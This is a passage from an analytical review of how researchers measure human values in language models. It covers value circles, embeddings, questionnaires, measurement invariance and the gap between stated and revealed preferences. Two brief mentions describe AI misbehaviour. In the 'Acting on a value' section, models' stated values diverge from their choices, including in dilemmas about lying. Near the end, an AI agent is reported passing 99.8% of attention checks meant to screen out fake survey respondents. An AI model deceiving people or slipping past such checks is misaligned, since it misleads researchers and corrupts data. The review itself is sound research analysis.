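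The high rank correlations with people are inconclusive. Social desirability may influence people's ratings too, so someone who just picked the most respectable answers would rank the values much as people do. Forcing models to choose between two equally respectable values would be more informative. Didenko and colleagues built their benchmark from such choices, but they also cite a warning that forced choices may replace one distortion with another.

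### Does the questionnaire measure the same thing in models?

A more fundamental objection concerns what the numbers mean, even if they are perfectly stable. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, a position paper from 2025, Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers cannot interpret a model's score on a human test as they would a person's until they have tested for measurement invariance. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) makes the same argument about personality. Measurement invariance means that the same relation between trait and answer holds in both groups. In the usual statistical model, the rating of item i is

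xᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here ξ is how important the value is to the respondent, λᵢ is how strongly the rating depends on that importance, τᵢ is the item's baseline and εᵢ is noise. If people and models have different baselines, the same rating can reflect different levels of importance. If λᵢ also differs, a one-point rise in the rating reflects a different change in importance for each group.

The explanations that Segerer collected suggest how baselines could differ. DeepSeek's explanation for a low rating on an item about success was "As an AI, I don't have personal goals". Gemini chose "a little like me", with the explanation that it doesn't want to impress anyone but its developers do evaluate its performance. The two models described themselves similarly but gave different ratings, so DeepSeek's low scores for achievement and power may reflect a strict reading of the items rather than a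 collectivist outlook. GPT-4's odd ranking with the basic prompt could have a similar cause, since a chatbot follows rules all the time but has no family or close friends to care for.

Reliable answers don't show that questionnaire items have the same meaning for models as for people. Supporters of questionnaires can point out that Hadar-Shoval and colleagues report good reliability, and that Han, Choi and colleagues found Cronbach's alphas between 0.76 and 0.96 with the 44 models as respondents. But alpha rises with the number of items. With 25 items, a mean correlation of 0.2 between them gives an alpha of 0.86. A high alpha also shows only that some models consistently rate a group of items higher than other models do. Validating items on people, as *Value Portrait* does, doesn't establish that they have the same meaning for models either, since Sühr and colleagues question whether such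 items transfer to models.

The Value Anchor maps are better evidence, because they show that models can relate the values to each other much as people do. However, the maps describe characters that a model plays on request, and similar maps don't establish the equal baselines needed to compare scores. Schwartz and Cieciuch could not show that scores are comparable even between human groups, so claims that a model gives universalism more weight than people do are the least secure results of this research. Rankings of values within one model are somewhat safer, but a misread item can distort those too.

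### Compared with item embeddings

Embeddings avoid most of these problems because the model doesn't answer any questions. An item's embedding is fixed, so it doesn't depend on the order of answer options or on a role the model is told to play. But results vary widely between embedding models, and embeddings don't contain priorities. The embedding of "It is important to her to care for nature" represents what the sentence is about, not whether the model or anyone else agrees with it.

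Models' questionnaire answers do contain priorities among values, but those priorities depend on the instructions, and the structure among the values depends on how researchers create variation in the answers. It would be useful to compare the 171 correlations between values from a chatbot's Value Anchor answers with those from item embeddings. If the two sets agreed with each other more closely than either agrees with people's answers, both would probably reflect the same information about how the items are worded. If the chatbot's answers matched people's better, especially for pairs of values where the embeddings match poorly, the model would contain information about people that the item embeddings do not capture.

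## What would agreement with human data show about a model's values?

A close match between item embeddings and survey data is evidence of how a model represents statements about values, but not of which values it favours, because people with exactly the opposite priorities would produce the same match.

### Reversing every rating

Suppose everyone who ever filled in the PVQ-RR had given the opposite answer, so that each rating r became 7 − r. "Very much like me" (6) would turn into "not like me at all" (1), and "like me" (5) into "not like me" (2). Three invented people show the effect:

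| | Benevolence | Universalism | Power | Benevolence, reversed | Universalism, reversed | Power, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Person B | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Person C | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Mean | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

In the original ratings, these people care about others and have little interest in power, but in the reversed ratings they put power first. The correlations are still the same on both sides of the table: 0.5 between benevolence and universalism, −1 between benevolence and power, and −0.5 between universalism and power.

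The reason is that the mean x̄ becomes 7 − x̄, so a rating's deviation from it becomes

(7 − x) − (7 − x̄) = −(x − x̄)

Every deviation changes sign, but the correlations stay the same because each one multiplies deviations in pairs, so the two minus signs cancel. Cronbach's alpha also stays the same because it depends only on variances, which come from squared deviations. The MDS map doesn't change either, because the program computes it from the correlations.

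The argument also holds when ratings are centred within each person. Each person's mean rating also becomes 7 minus its old value, so every centred score changes sign. In Schwartz and Cieciuch's data, the median for benevolence–caring would change from 0.79 to −0.79, and the median for power–dominance from −1.40 to 1.40.

All the figures that Pellert and colleagues report for agreement with human data would therefore be the same if people everywhere prized power and cared nothing for kindness, so we cannot infer a model's priorities from these figures.

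Survey ratings contain priorities, which the correlations discard, but item embeddings contain no ratings at all. A researcher could still try to rank the nineteen values from "unimportant" to "important" using the software that Yanitski and Westbury describe, which can place items along a line between two opposite words. This would be worth trying because survey data could contradict the result. But the ranking would reflect how the training text describes each value, and a model can represent the fact that people admire honesty and still give dishonest answers.

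### What a competent reader knows

The match with human data does support the more modest claim that the best embedding model represents which value statements are alike, and to some extent which conflict, roughly as a competent reader would.

People can produce much of the circle just by comparing what the values mean. In *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations* (2018), Coelho, Hanel and colleagues had 1,086 people in Britain and Brazil make such comparisons, mostly without rating how important the values are. In one of the seven studies, 109 psychology students judged the similarity of 16 values, such as wealth, equality and social order, on a scale from 0 to 100. In another, people compared Schwartz's ten original values, each with a short definition.

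MDS maps of these judgments resembled Schwartz's layout. After Procrustes alignment, the correlation with the theory was 0.86 for the students, and 0.89 and 0.92 for the British and Brazilian samples that compared the ten values. Other tasks gave lower correlations, down to 0.68. When people sorted values into piles, self-enhancement blended with openness to change, and self-transcendence with conservation. These tests used a theoretical layout with only four positions, one for each higher-order group, so the results don't confirm the finer order. Some details were also wrong, such as the placement of security next to power.

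Someone can therefore draw a rough circle of the values without holding any of them, and an embedding model can produce a similar map without having motives. Coelho and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which the judged similarity of two values correlated at only −0.26 with the difference in importance that people gave them, so knowing that two values are alike is little help in predicting whether a person cares about them equally.

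These similarity judgments would make a good second benchmark. Coelho and colleagues have published their data, so a researcher could embed the same 16 values and compare the similarity of each of the 120 pairs with the human judgments. If embeddings matched judgments of meaning more closely than they matched correlations between importance ratings, that would support the comparison with a competent reader.

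### Recognising a value in a text

A model may represent values well without recognising them in a text, or recognise them without acting on them. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, who also ran the STONIC study of free-text replies, tested recognition separately in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026). They gave models 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten original values, and asked them to name the value each text expressed most clearly, followed by two runners-up. For example, self-direction is the correct label for a text stating, roughly, that people have to study and gain knowledge on their own.

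The team ran 21 models and left one out of the main analysis because it often returned unusable output. On average, the other 20 named the right value first for 68.3% of the texts and included it among their three choices for 89.2%. Guessing would give 10% and 30%. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, got 85.9% of its first choices right.

Two people also labelled each text, and their judgments matched the reference label 78.1% of the time. The reference labels came from two language models, and the researchers kept only the texts on which both agreed, about a third of those both had labelled. Texts that two models label the same way are probably easier for a third model to label, so the comparison doesn't show that Gemma recognises values better than people do. Faulty labels don't explain most of the errors, because the average rose only to 70.6% on the 611 texts where both people confirmed the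 label.

The models' errors partly follow Schwartz's circle. Neighbouring values made up 50.9% of the wrong first choices, against 24.4% expected if each model had kept its usual preference for certain labels but otherwise erred at random. Opposite values made up 6.4%, against an expected 10.8%. This is evidence of value structure in chatbots' behaviour, obtained without embeddings or questionnaires.

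However, the errors are also asymmetric. Models labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism. They tended to classify demands for fair treatment of everyone as kindness towards particular people. Even a perfect map would not predict this asymmetry, because the distance between two values on a map is the same in both directions. One Qwen model labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, so any study that used it to label values would find far too little universalism.

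### Acting on a value

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from people's choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models. A model's stated preferences are the principles it gives in answer to general questions, and its revealed preferences are the patterns in its decisions in concrete situations.

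*Knowing But Not Doing* compares models' questionnaire answers with their choices of action, using Schwartz's ten values. Ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, completed the 40-item questionnaire and answered multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit. Each question offered four actions expressing four different values, and the researchers counted how often a model chose each value. The questionnaire scores correlated with these choices at only 0.32, compared with 0.41 for 47 Americans who did both tasks.

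These correlations are imprecise because each compares only ten pairs of numbers. For a correlation of 0.32 over ten pairs, the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.39 to 0.79. The study therefore shows that models' statements and choices differ, but not by how much, and it can't show that models are less consistent than people.

Another difficulty is that an answer option can appeal to people whatever their values. In one question, a separated parent is upset that the other parent plans to take their three-year-old to a new partner's house without discussing it first. The options are to insist on being consulted, propose a meeting about their agreement, focus on how much the child will enjoy the day, or remind the other parent of family traditions. Many people would recommend the meeting simply because it is good advice.

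The results suggest that this happened often. The choices of any two models correlated at 0.99 or more, and the models' average correlated at 0.99 with the human average, although individual people differed widely. If the options for some values usually contain better advice, the choices measure the quality of the options as well as the chooser's priorities. Researchers could have independent judges rate the advice first, then use only questions whose options they rated equally good.

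*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) also finds a gap between stated and revealed values, using dilemmas about risky behaviour by AI systems and a list of values other than Schwartz's. The two rankings correlated at −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy fourteenth when asked about their values and first in their choices. Because the list is short, neither correlation is clearly different from zero. But the models' choices were more consistent across contexts than their statements were across prompts, so unstable choices are unlikely to explain the gap. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites other comparisons in which statements and choices diverged.

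*Knowing But Not Doing* also tested whether models can pick the action that expresses a named value. Four models did so 88.7% of the time on average. They did slightly worse when told to answer as a person who strongly holds the value. The drop was largest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 3.9% on average and 6.6% for achievement. The paper calls this resistance to role-play, but some of it may be good judgment, since a person who strongly values achievement doesn't always choose the most ambitious option, for example in a family dispute.

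All these choices are still answers to hypothetical questions. A model that sends emails or spends money on someone's behalf might choose differently.

### Embedding models and assistants

Pellert and colleagues also found the circle in different models from the ones in these tests of recognition and choice. Theirs were embedding models, which don't generate replies. One of the five, gemini-embedding-exp-03-07, shares its name with Google's Gemini assistant, but its map is not evidence of how the assistant would advise a separated parent.

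An embedding model and an assistant can be built from the same language model. For example, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which Yanitski and Westbury used, started out as a Qwen3 language model. But developers also train assistants to give helpful and safe replies. Embedding models don't go through that training, which is a likely source of an assistant's priorities.

### Distance from a country's map

Pellert and colleagues suggest measuring a model's cultural leaning by the congruence between its map and each country's map. This would avoid the problems of having a chatbot answer a questionnaire. But the small differences between countries' maps have little to do with what people usually mean by a country's values.

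Across the 49 groups, congruence with the pooled map had a standard deviation of only 0.021 on one dimension and 0.044 on the other. Priorities varied more noticeably, with the middle half of the groups ranging from −0.94 to −0.33 on tradition and from −1.59 to −0.99 on power–resources, or about 0.6 points on a six-point scale. Comparing such averages between countries is risky, but tradition can matter far more in one country than in another and still have the same position on the map, and the reversed ratings are an extreme example of this.

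There is also a statistical trap. Let a be the model's congruence with the pooled map and b the country's. If all three maps stay in the same alignment, and one treats each map as a single list of coordinates, the congruence between the model and the country is

ab + c · √(1 − a²) · √(1 − b²)

Here c is the cosine similarity between the model's departures from the pooled map and the country's departures from it, so a cultural leaning would show up in c. Suppose c is zero for every country, so the model leans towards none of them, and a is 0.85, as for the best embedding model. The model's congruence would then be 0.83 with a country whose b is 0.98, and 0.77 with one whose b is 0.90. The model would therefore seem closest to whichever country has the most typical map.

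More developed societies tended to have more typical maps on the second dimension. The proposed method could therefore make language models appear to lean towards the values of rich countries even if they don't. Many readers would find that result plausible, which makes the error harder to notice.

Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing countries on c instead of on congruence. They would also need to check that a country's departures from the pooled map are stable, for instance by splitting its sample in half, because *Structural equivalence of the values domain across cultures* attributes some of these departures to chance. A high c could then mean, for example, that the model and people in some country both associate tradition with benevolence unusually closely, and the model may have learned that association from similar sources. A high c still wouldn't show that the model favours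 tradition as much as people there do.

*ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025) compared the priorities of five models with those of 112 people from seven countries. The models and the people rated 56 values in scenarios such as healthcare and education. DeepSeek-R1's ratings agreed most with people's, with an average score of 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. Every model's ratings agreed least with those of respondents from India.

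This study measures the right quantity, but with only 16 people per country. The score also seems to count only the values that people and models reject, so the Indian respondents' score could be low just because they rejected few values. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes models can report their own values accurately, which is doubtful given the gap between what models say they value and what they choose.

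### What makes a test a measure of values?

Psychologists have long disagreed about what a test must do to count as a measure of something. Yanitski and Westbury apply several positions in that debate to item embeddings. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that a psychological concept gets its meaning from a network of lawful relations connecting it with behaviour, observations and other concepts.

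From this point of view, the match between embeddings and survey correlations counts in favour of the method, because it is one such relation, but it covers only a small part of the network. For people, the network extends beyond the questionnaire. For example, people who rate power highly tend to be less agreeable. Item embeddings cannot supply such a link, because each one represents a sentence rather than a person or model, so there are no individual scores to relate to behaviour.

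A study of blogs shows that a circle of values can establish little about individuals. In *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) used language models to extract opinions from 791 blogs and judge whether each opinion supported or opposed a value. They averaged the judgments to score each blogger on each value. A map based on the correlations between these scores broadly resembled Schwartz's circle, although conservation lay far from the other three groups of values. They take the resemblance as evidence of validity.

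They also scored the blogs with an established method that counts words associated with each value. For the four higher-order groups, the two methods' scores correlated at only 0.04 to 0.09, so at least one method must be poor at identifying which bloggers hold which values. It could be the new one, even though its map is roughly correct.

Denny Borsboom and colleagues rejected the network view in 2004, arguing that a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and causes the test's results. In a survey, a person's concern for nature is supposed to cause a high rating on the item about nature. The item's embedding would stay the same no matter how much anyone cared about nature. By Borsboom's standard, embeddings can measure what the items mean but not anyone's values.

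Steering comes closer to that standard, because researchers add a direction to a model's internal activations and observe how its answers change. However, the model may not normally use that direction.

Jana Uher's criticism also applies to the human data. Uher (2025) argues that ratings are judgments about statements, not measurements of what the statements describe, and calls confusing the two psychology's cardinal error. If this is right, the circle of values found in human ratings is weaker evidence about motives than it seems. Pellert and colleagues hold the more conventional view that ratings reflect conscious self-assessment, while embeddings reflect regularities in language. They suggest the two agree because both draw on shared meanings, which is compatible with Uher's argument.

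### A tool for writing questionnaires

These objections don't count against using embeddings to write better questionnaires, because there researchers want to examine the wording itself. Three humility items had an alpha of only 0.46 in the best embedding model, which would have been a useful warning before anyone collected answers from 49 groups.

Embeddings could also reveal items that are too similar, such as the two about ambition and success that complicated Schwartz and Cieciuch's model of the self-enhancement values in 13 groups. If this works, questionnaire writers could find such pairs in a draft within minutes. Nobody seems to have reported this check for the PVQ-RR, though it requires no new data.

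Yanitski and Westbury describe several other uses of embeddings, such as helping to find questionnaires that measure the same thing under different names, or different things under the same name. Wulff and Mata compared 459 personality scales this way and flagged 504 possible cases for experts to review. Jung and Seo used embeddings to choose items for a 30-item personality questionnaire, which performed about as well as short versions based on people's answers.

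Analyzing the wording is faster and cheaper than surveying people, and it doesn't rely on respondents. Pellert and colleagues point out that large pilot samples are expensive and that respondents get tired or lose interest. Online answers are also becoming less trustworthy. Yanitski and Westbury cite an AI agent that passed 99.8% of the attention checks meant to screen out careless or fake respondents.

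Keeping only the items with the most similar embeddings will produce a narrow scale and may discard good items. It would therefore be sensible to use embeddings to decide which items need rewriting or closer testing, and then give the questionnaire to people. Pellert and colleagues likewise present their method as a complement to human data, not a replacement.

### Kinds of evidence about a model's values

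| Evidence | Can it show value structure? | Can it show value priorities? | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item embeddings | Yes, for the meanings of the items | No, because they contain no ratings | Items can be similar because they share a topic, and the models are not assistants |
| Activations | Yes, for texts that express the values | Not from the directions alone | The labels on the texts can produce the circle |
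| Steering | Yes, if raising one value also raises its neighbours and lowers its opposites | No, only how a change inside the model affects them | The direction may play no part in the model's ordinary answers |
| Self-report | Yes, if answers vary across personas or prompts | Yes, but only stated priorities | Answers depend on the instructions and may differ from choices |
| Choices | Yes, if researchers compare choices across many personas or models | Yes, for the situations tested | Some options are better advice whatever the model's values, and hypothetical choices may differ from real actions |
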